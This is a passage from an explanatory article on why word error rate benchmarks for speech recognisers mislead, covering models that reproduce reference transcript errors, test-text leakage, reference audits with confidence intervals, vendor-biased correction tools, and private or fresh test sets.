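The researchers also tested whether the encoder, which turns sound into activations, or the decoder, which turns those activations into words, was responsible. In Cohere, Canary and Granite, they replaced the encoder's activations for the disputed words with ones computed from a short clip. This often removed words that the reference had wrongly added, but it never restored words that the reference had left out. The decoder can therefore skip words even when it receives a usable representation of them. When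 Phi-4 translated the opening of a speech into Spanish instead of transcribing it, the missing courtesy phrase reappeared 61% of the time.

Several of these models have learned more than one way of transcribing, and the sound of the whole recording helps determine which one they use. They transcribe speech that sounds like the VoxPopuli test in the VoxPopuli style, including its mistakes, but produce an ordinary transcript when the same sentence is spoken in an unfamiliar voice. This requires only a learned association between a kind of sound and a kind of text. The experiments give no reason to think that a model represents being tested or aims to score well.

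The case is strongest for Cohere, Canary and Parakeet, which responded to nearly every intervention. Granite and Phi-4 copy about as much as Parakeet, but each did not respond to some of the interventions that worked on the others, so a single explanation may not cover all six systems.

### When context is a fair clue

A recogniser is supposed to use context. Someone who hears "the captain of the" and then a cough can reasonably write "ship", and a speaker's accent or the noise in a room can help identify an unclear word. Lebryk and colleagues accept this, but object to cues that help predict the reference's wording without adding evidence that the speaker said it.

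For the silenced numbers, they tried to separate the two with a measure they call audio lift:

audio lift = [log p(number | recording) − log p(number | silence)] / number of characters

p is the probability the model gives to the correct number. For the first probability, the model receives the surrounding text and the recording with only the number silenced. For the second, it receives the same text and a completely silent recording. A positive value means that the remaining audio raised the model's probability for the correct number.

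A positive lift alone proves little, because later words in the recording may reveal the number. It is more useful to compare different voices reading the same sentence. Cohere's average lift was 1.52 on the real recordings, 0.92 with clones of new parliamentary speakers and 0.54 with a stock voice. For a four-character number, these averages would multiply its probability by about 440, 40 and 9. The meaning of the sentence can't explain the difference, because the words are the same in all three cases.

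Whisper's lift instead rose from 0.70 on the real recordings to 1.01 with the stock voice, which suggests synthetic speech doesn't lower the measure by itself. Canary showed a clear drop between the real recordings and the new speakers' clones, and Phi-4 showed a marginal one. Granite and Higgs showed no clear difference. The evidence that a familiar-sounding recording helps models fill in missing numbers therefore comes mainly from two models.

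### Where the habit could come from

The study examined finished models, so it can't show how they acquired the behaviour. The least suspicious explanation is that they learned it in ordinary training. Developers are free to use VoxPopuli's official training portion, whose transcripts went through the same process as the test references. Nvidia's model card for Parakeet, *parakeet tdt 0.6b v2*, lists VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech among the training data, along with Europarl-ASR, another collection of parliamentary speech. If parliamentary transcripts regularly omit a spoken "thank you", a model trained on them will learn to omit it. A model could also have learned to write "1" for "1,600" if the fault that shortened the number in the test also affected the training transcripts.

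The labelling experiments by Wagner and colleagues make this more plausible. When one transcription style always comes with one kind of recording, a system could use the sound of the recording in place of their style labels, even if the developer neither intended nor noticed it.

Ordinary training doesn't easily explain why the trigger is so narrow. A model that had learned a rule for parliamentary speech in general should also apply it to speeches from 2026, but most of the high-copying models applied it much less to those. Some developers may have trained on the test recordings, knowingly or not. Or they may have repeatedly picked whichever version scored best on the leaderboard, which would favour versions that happened to copy.

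A third possibility is that the Parliament's recordings have changed. VoxPopuli's date from 2009 to 2020, and different microphones or audio compression since then could make newer recordings sound different. A voice clone may reproduce some of the older recordings' sound along with the voice. Cloning speakers from the same years who don't appear in the transcribed data would help to separate this effect from that of training on the test. Wang and colleagues also released about 24,000 hours of English parliamentary audio without transcripts, which could be used for this.

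Familiarity with particular speakers seems a poor explanation for the copying. Wang and colleagues kept the training and test speakers separate, but in the version on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the leaderboard, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion. If the models had memorised how those speakers' speeches were edited, they should copy more of the errors in those speakers' test clips. The six high-copying models reproduced 22% of the errors for speakers in the training portion and 26% for the others.

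The amount of training data may matter too. Most of the high-copying models trained on less than a million hours of speech, whereas Qwen3 ASR trained on 40 million. All 543 hours of transcribed English in VoxPopuli would make up about 0.5% of Parakeet's 120,000 hours, but only about 0.0014% of Qwen3's. A large and varied collection could dilute the transcription habits of any one source. But there are only 11 models, and they differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis worth testing.

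In July 2026, Ayllon and colleagues described the first results as evidence of "audio-level memorization". The August paper makes a weaker claim, leaving open whether the cause is memorisation, leaked data or the way developers select models. That caution is right, because a model that learned a habit from the official training data could produce many of the same results as one that memorised the test clips.

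Hume also has a commercial interest. It sells voice models and runs its own benchmark with private recordings, and a study that casts doubt on public tests makes private ones more attractive. However, none of the 11 models is Hume's, and the team has published its code and the models' raw output, so other researchers can check the main result without relying on the company. Eric Bezzam, who co-wrote the post, helps organise the leaderboard at Hugging Face, and the leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that reports two of the tests for all its models.

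All 11 models are open, so no commercial system was tested. Google's Chirp 2 would be an obvious one to test, because it was the only system whose score got worse when Artificial Analysis corrected VoxPopuli's reference transcripts.

### When the test's text leaks

Many new recognisers contain a large language model that was trained on huge amounts of text before processing any speech, and that text may include the sentences of a speech benchmark. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, includes books containing 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences in LibriSpeech's development and test sets (62%). For the English part of Common Voice, in which volunteers read out sentences from Wikipedia and other sources, the Pile contains 10,388 of 32,796 (32%).

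Finding a test sentence in the training text doesn't show that it improved a score. To measure the effect, the team at Samsung trained pairs of language models from scratch on the same amount of text, but included 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences in the training text of only one model in each pair. The model trained on the books gave the leaked sentences a higher probability, and the effect was greatest in the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Adding more unrelated text didn't weaken the effect.

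The researchers then built recognisers from the largest models. They kept the language model and the speech encoder fixed and trained only a small component to connect them. The table gives the WER of the recogniser without the leak, then of the one with the leak, each averaged over five runs.

| LibriSpeech set | Sentences that leaked | Sentences that did not leak |
|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | 3.59%, 3.77% | 3.28%, 2.77% |
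| Development, other | 6.51%, 5.93% | 7.39%, 7.01% |
| Test, clean | 3.94%, 3.50% | 3.96%, 3.61% |
| Test, other | 6.85%, 6.97% | 6.88%, 6.89% |

On average, WER fell by 0.18 points on the leaked sentences and by 0.31 points on the others. If the leak had helped the recogniser reproduce the test, the leaked sentences should have improved more. Tseng and colleagues found that the recogniser gave the leaked sentences a higher probability, but they think the increase was usually too small to change which candidate transcript ranked first.

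Leaked text is therefore a poor explanation for the copying on VoxPopuli. It can't easily explain why a model would change its transcript when only the voice changes. Cohere also copied more than any other model in the study, even though neither it nor Parakeet is built around a large language model.

However, the Samsung experiment tested a mild form of contamination. The language model received the test sentences as plain text, usually once, and never with the recordings. Training a recogniser on the test audio and its references teaches it the link between the two directly, which could affect WER much more.

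## How can an evaluator account for errors in the reference?

An evaluator can rarely afford a perfect reference. It takes much less work to find out how wrong the existing one is, correct the errors that matter most and report the rest. The order of the steps matters:

1. Write down the transcription convention and the normalisation rules.
2. Estimate the reference error rate, r, by having people listen to a sample.
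3. Correct the mistakes, and mark alternatives where more than one wording is acceptable.
4. Score every system again, using the same rules for all of them.
5. Report the old and new scores, with an interval that reflects the size of the sample.

The convention comes first because anyone who has already seen the scores knows which system each choice would help.

### Settling the convention

The transcription guide that Beck and colleagues used for their call-centre test is a good model. Transcribers typed every hesitation with a hash in front ("#um"), ended unfinished words with a tilde ("he~ hello") and put empty double brackets where they couldn't make out the speech. They kept each speaker's grammar, wrote numbers as spoken and used American spelling for all 14 accents.

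Marking hesitations in a transcript, for example as "#um", saves work later. A script can delete every "#um" to make a cleaner reference, but adding missing hesitations to a clean transcript requires listening to the recordings again. So an evaluator who doesn't yet know which style users will want should start with a marked verbatim transcript.

Even a detailed guide leaves some differences in format. Beck and colleagues added normalisation rules for their own data to the Open ASR Leaderboard's usual rules, which lowered WER by about 0.8 to 1.1 points for every model. The drop was similar across models, so it hardly affects the ranking, but anyone who scored a new model without the extra rules would get a WER about a point too high. It therefore helps that the team published its script with the recordings.

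Standard normalisation misses some equivalent spellings, such as "healthcare" and "health care". Klebanoff (2026), in *Why your word error rate (WER) benchmark might be lying to you*, a post from the speech recognition company AssemblyAI, recommends adding a list of them. That is sensible, but the list should draw on the output of several systems. If an evaluator compiles it from one recogniser's mismatches, that recogniser's spellings will be accepted while other systems' equivalent spellings still count as errors. Ayllon and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the scoring rules of their voice benchmark before looking at any model's output.

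### An audit with numbers

In a hypothetical test of 20,000 words, a recogniser's output has 1,000 mismatches with the reference, for a WER of 5%. For each mismatch, judges listen to the audio and see the two versions in random order, without knowing which came from the machine. They decide that the reference is wrong in 450 cases, the system is wrong in 450, and both versions are acceptable in 100.

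Based on the disagreements alone, the recogniser's error rate would be 450 in 20,000, or 2.25%. But the system and the reference sometimes make the same mistake, which comparing the two texts can't reveal. The judges therefore also check a random 500 of the 19,000 words on which the texts agree, and find two that are wrong in both. This rate of 0.4% suggests about 76 shared errors in the 19,000 words.

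| Comparison of the texts | Judges' finding | Words | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Reference wrong | 450 | 2.25% |
| Differ | System wrong | 450 | 2.25% |
| Differ | Both acceptable | 100 | 0.50% |
| Agree | Both wrong (estimate) | 76 | 0.38% |
| Agree | Both right (estimate) | 18,924 | 94.62% |

The system's true error rate is (450 + 76) / 20,000, or about 2.6%, roughly half the measured 5%. The reference error rate is also about 2.6%, because the judges happened to find the two texts wrong equally often.

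An estimate based on only two errors is imprecise. The exact binomial method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 1.44% for the share of agreed words that are wrong. That is 9 to 273 shared errors in 19,000 words, so the true error rate could be between 2.3% and 3.6%. Even the upper end is well below 5%, so the main finding holds, but the range is too wide to support a claim that this system is half a point better than another.

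Checking more of the agreed words is the best way to narrow the interval. Finding 20 errors in 5,000 words would shrink it to between 2.5% and 2.8%. Finding no errors in the first 500 words would not have shown that errors among the agreed words were negligible. If 0.6% of the agreed words were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about one time in twenty, yet they would add more than half a percentage point to the true error rate.

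The judges could instead save time on the mismatches by checking a random 200 of the 1,000. If they found the system wrong in 90 of those, the uncertainty from that part of the audit would be only about 0.3 points either way.

Some practical details affect the result:

- Judges should listen to short stretches of audio, not look up single words. If the speaker said "thank you" and both texts omit it, there is no word in either text to check.
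- The stretches should come from many different recordings. Mistakes cluster, and the binomial interval assumes that they don't, so a sample from a few bad calls would make the estimate look more precise than it is.
- Judges need a "neither is right" option. The invented audit never needed it, but a real one will.
- Two judges should hear at least some of the same items. If they often disagree, the split between reference errors and system errors is itself uncertain.

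The interval covers only these 20,000 words. Resampling whole recordings or speakers gives a better idea of how well the system would do on other recordings.

### Transcribing again without seeing the first version

The audit needs people whose judgement doesn't depend on the text they are checking. The simplest way is to have several people transcribe the same recording separately, as Dheram and colleagues did for Amazon's voice assistant. If two of the three transcripts matched, that version became the reference. Otherwise, a fourth person picked one of the three or wrote a new version.

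For most speakers, all three transcripts matched on 51.0% of utterances, two matched on 32.2%, and none matched on 16.9%. The fourth person was needed only when none matched, so the process took about 3.2 transcripts per utterance. That is affordable for short commands to a voice assistant but would be expensive for hour-long meetings.

The method is weakest for the 32.2% of utterances where one person heard something different from the other two, because the majority version was accepted without anyone listening again. An evaluator with a little more money could send a sample of those to the fourth person as well, and count how often the outvoted transcriber was right. Another weakness is that the fourth person saw the three earlier versions, so that judgement wasn't blind.

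The figures also show that difficulty is concentrated in certain utterances. If every utterance were equally hard, the transcribers' mistakes were independent, and two wrong versions never matched, full agreement on 51% of utterances would imply a three-way split on only about 10%, but the actual figure is 16.9%. A small random sample can easily contain too few of the hard utterances, so it helps to sample extra noisy or heavily accented speech and weight the results to match the full test. Anyone comparing groups of speakers needs a separate estimate of r for each group.

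### Letting a recogniser choose what to recheck

Beck and colleagues used a cheaper method for their 129 hours of calls. Their 85 transcribers worked without an automatic draft, and more experienced annotators reviewed the results. The team then used a recogniser to find segments worth listening to again.

An ordinary recogniser would have raised far too many false alarms because it also makes mistakes, so the team biased it towards the existing transcript. For each segment, they mixed a general model of English word sequences with one built from the words the transcriber had typed. The recogniser would depart from the transcript only when the sound strongly supported something else, or when the transcript was very unlikely as English. The software flagged a segment if the recogniser's output differed from the transcript by at least four words and its confidence in every word was high enough.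 The team set those thresholds to flag 10% of all segments.

People checked the flagged segments by listening to them, without seeing the recogniser's output, so they could not simply approve its suggestion. About 40% of these segments had minor faults, which the team corrected.

That 40% is the share of faulty segments in the most suspicious tenth of the data, not the reference error rate. The check therefore found faults in about 4% of all segments, and a faulty segment may have just one wrong word. The check also didn't measure how many faults remain in the other 90%. If only 5% of those unflagged segments had a fault, that would be more faulty segments than the check found. This is quite plausible given the four-word threshold. The average hand-marked segment lasts about five seconds, so a single "is" for "was" would never trigger a review.

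Sending a few hundred unflagged segments through the same review would have answered the question at little cost.

### How a correction can favour one system

AssemblyAI offers a tool that goes further by showing reviewers what the recogniser wrote. According to Klebanoff, the company built it after customers reported that its new model, Universal-3 Pro, had a higher error rate than its older models. Much of the difference came from inserted words. When staff listened to the audio, they found that the vast majority of these insertions were spoken words that the human transcriber had missed.

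The explanation is credible, although neither of the company's posts on the subject gives a count. Human transcribers tend to leave out short acknowledgements and repeated words, and most systems scored better when other organisations corrected public references. *Word error rate is broken* (Foster, 2026), the company's account of a workshop on the subject, describes a medical conversation in which the reference lacked "I want" and playing back the audio showed that the model was right.

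The tool runs Universal-3 Pro on the customer's recordings and lists every place where the model's output differs from the reference. For each difference, the reviewer can play the audio and mark whether AssemblyAI was right, AssemblyAI was wrong, or neither version is correct. The WER changes on screen with each decision. Klebanoff and Foster both suggest reusing the corrected files to compare AssemblyAI with its competitors.

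That last step is a problem even if the reviewer makes every decision correctly. Suppose two invented systems, A and B, are tested on 20,000 words, and the reference has 526 errors. Each system also gets 526 words wrong and copies 76 of the reference's errors, though not the same 76. Leaving differences of style aside, a reviewer then corrects the reference wherever System A disagrees with it and is right.

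| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 526 (2.6%) | 526 (2.6%) |
| Mismatches with the original reference | 900 (4.5%) | 900 (4.5%) |
| Mismatches after the reviewer checks only A's disagreements | 450 (2.3%) | 602 (3.0%) |
| Mismatches after a full correction | 526 (2.6%) | 526 (2.6%) |

The two systems are equally accurate and started with the same score, but after the review A appears to make a quarter fewer errors than B. The review fixed the 76 reference errors that B had copied, so B no longer gets credit for them. It did not fix the 76 that A had copied, because A and the reference agreed there, so A still gets credit for those errors and B still loses marks for being correct.

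A reviewer who sees the machine's version is also likely to favour it. A mumbled word can sound like "fantasy" or "fantasies" depending on which the reviewer has just read, so the first version on the screen has an advantage even if it is wrong. In AssemblyAI's tool the answers name the company, and the reviewer can watch its error rate fall with every decision in its favour. This bias can arise without bad faith, but a company that sells a recogniser has an obvious interest in a test that starts from its own output. A customer comparing vendors should not use references corrected this way unless the other vendors' disagreements with the reference are reviewed in the same way.

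Several safeguards reduce the bias:

- **Pool the disagreements of many systems.** In the invented example, reviewing B's mismatches as well as A's would expose all the errors in the reference. The systems should come from different developers, because related models may share mistakes.
- **Hide the sources.** The reviewer should see the reference and the systems' versions in random order, with no names and no running score. Ayllon and colleagues did this for people rating synthetic voices: raters heard shuffled clips and did not know which model had produced them.
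- **Play the audio first.** If the judge types what they hear before any version appears, nobody can suggest an answer to them.
- **Check some words on which everything agrees.** A pool still can't reveal a mistake that every system shares with the reference.

Pooling requires more listening than a consensus panel, but it also catches errors that some of the systems copy. A panel is enough for a rough value of r, but an evaluator who is about to publish a ranking should use pooling.

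An AI model that can process audio can judge the easy cases, provided it isn't related to a system in the test, but people should settle the close ones. Ayllon and colleagues compared such models with human raters, though on synthetic speech and not on transcripts. The models agreed with people fairly well when there was a stated answer to verify, such as whether the voice had read the correct number, but did much worse when the decision depended on listening alone. Deciding whether a speaker mumbled "is" or "was" looks more like the second kind of task.

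### Private test sets

Developers can still train on a public reference after it has been corrected, so an evaluator may keep the test secret. In May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 private test sets to the Open ASR Leaderboard, about 30 hours of English in total. Appen and DataoceanAI, which sell speech data, supplied them. The recordings include read and spontaneous speech with American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. In November, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more varieties.

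Developers submit a model and report its public scores. The organisers check those scores and run the private tests themselves. The site then publishes averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, because a developer could use that to work out which company's data to buy to improve a weak result.

In the formula m = e + r − b − s, a private test set lowers s, the share of words on which the system and the reference make the same mistake. It doesn't change r, so the noise floor remains. But the reference errors now penalise every system by a similar amount, because no one has had the chance to train a system on them, so the ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than their scores.

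Secrecy doesn't remove shared mistakes altogether. Hugging Face asked both companies not to give the test recordings to their customers, but accepts that training on similar data from the same company could help a model, which is partly why it uses more than one supplier. Wei Chu, a researcher at the speech company Olewave, pointed out in a comment on the announcement that both companies sell training data to speech recognition developers. The organisers replied that this is why they leave the private sets out of the default average. The default ranking so still depends on public recordings, but users can add the private sets to see how each model's rank changes.

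The larger drawback of a private reference is that outsiders can't check it and have to trust the organisers. Other people found the errors in VoxPopuli and Switchboard because they could download the recordings and listen to them. Hugging Face says it developed software to find noisy recordings and mismatched transcripts while preparing these sets, but its announcement gives no error rate for the references. An independent auditor with access to a sample could estimate r and publish the figure without releasing any recordings.

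One compromise is to split a collection into a public part and a private part. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, describe Indian English and Hindi sets split this way, with 4,888 speakers in all and no speaker in both parts. Anyone can check the public references for mistakes and learn the transcription convention. If both parts were made the same way, the error rate in the public references is also a fair guide to the rate in the private ones. A model whose accuracy drops much more than its rivals' from the public part to the private part has probably learned something about the public recordings.

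A private test also loses some of its secrecy when it includes commercial services that run only on the developer's own computers, because the evaluator has to send the developer the audio. The reference stays hidden, but the developer could keep the recordings and have people transcribe them, so the contract should forbid this.

### Fresh recordings

Instead of keeping a test secret, an evaluator can make new recordings after developers have finished training their models. Beck and colleagues did this for their call-centre test and then published everything, so anyone can check their references. Later models may have trained on the published calls, however, so an evaluator who relies on new recordings has to keep making them.

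Besides the 2026 parliamentary speeches, Lebryk and colleagues collected new audiobook recordings by narrators who had only recently become active. They recommend that benchmark builders separate training and test data by date or speaker instead of splitting one collection at random. A random split puts the same microphones, speakers and transcribers in both sets, so a model can easily learn patterns that help only on that test.

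New recordings do not necessarily have better references. The 2026 parliamentary transcripts, for example, omit courtesies. Ayllon and colleagues call withheld test sets necessary, and the evidence of copying supports this if the aim is to rank models fairly. But to measure absolute accuracy, evaluators need to audit a new or withheld test set just as they would an old public one.

Every new recording also needs a new transcript, so some researchers have tried to predict WER without one. In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate WER from two measures: how closely a transcript matches the audio when a neural network converts both into lists of numbers, and how much the transcript differs from the output of another strong recogniser. In tests on more than 40 recognisers and 14 data sets, the estimates differed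 from the WER computed from references by less than 10 percentage points.

That could be enough to notice that a recogniser fails badly on a new kind of audio, but it can't separate leading systems that are a few tenths of a point apart. Reference errors also still affect the method, because Waheed and colleagues trained the statistical model to predict WERs computed from ordinary references, which contain errors. And if the second recogniser makes the same mistake as the first, their agreement looks like a sign of accuracy.

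### What to report

A single corrected WER hides most of the decisions behind it. For the invented audit, a useful report could be as short as this:

The system's word error rate was 5.0% against the original verbatim reference. Judges who did not know the source of each version reviewed all 1,000 mismatches and 500 of the words on which the transcript and the reference agreed. They put the system's true error rate at 2.6% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.6%).

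If the evaluator corrects the reference, the report should also give each system's score before and after the correction, computed with the same version of the normalisation software. It should name the systems whose output the reviewers saw, since the correction could favour those systems. If the recordings are public, publishing the list of changes lets other people object to individual decisions.

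The difference between systems needs its own confidence interval, from a paired test on the same recordings. Separately, copied reference errors can create a false lead of up to twice the reference error rate, r. If a second audit finds that r has fallen to 0.2%, copying can't explain a lead of more than 0.4 percentage points. Smaller leads remain in doubt unless the evaluator also measures how many of the remaining reference errors each system copies.

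### When to measure something else

More listening eventually stops helping an evaluator choose a recogniser. Two signs of this are that the judges disagree about most of the remaining mismatches and that the leading recognisers' scores differ by less than the errors left in the reference could account for. It then makes more sense to test whether the transcript is good enough for its intended use.

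For many uses, a small number of words matter most. Foster recommends measuring a missed entity rate. The evaluator lists the items that matter, such as drug names or telephone numbers, and counts how many the transcript gets wrong. In AssemblyAI's figures from March 2026, its Universal-3 Pro missed 13.1% of names and 34.3% of email and web addresses, while ElevenLabs' Scribe 2 missed 15.3% and 62.1%. The company ran this test on its own customers' recordings, so the size of its lead deserves some caution. But with either system, a product that has to capture email addresses would need another safeguard, such as reading the address back to the caller.

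Item tests also need correct references, but these are much easier to check. The VoiceCodeBench test that Zhong and Bezzam describe is small enough for a few people to verify every value. Such values are also less ambiguous than conversation, because an account number has one right answer, while people transcribing conversation must decide whether to include fillers such as "um".

Foster's last step is to send part of a product's live traffic to the new recogniser and compare how often users complete their task, correct the text or contact support. This needs no reference, but the results also depend on the rest of the product. Users also can't correct mistakes they don't notice, so a wrong dose in a medical note might never appear in the figures. Where a mistake like that could do harm, somebody still has to compare the transcript with the recording.

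WER is still useful for tracking changes. Foster argues that it gives a clean signal when a team compares successive versions of a model on the same test set. But the company's own customers made such a comparison and concluded that the better model was worse. The signal is clean only if both versions treat the reference's errors in the same way, which isn't the case when the new version starts to catch words the transcriber missed. When a new version's score gets worse, a team can listen to fifty of the new mismatches before deciding whether to go back to the old one.
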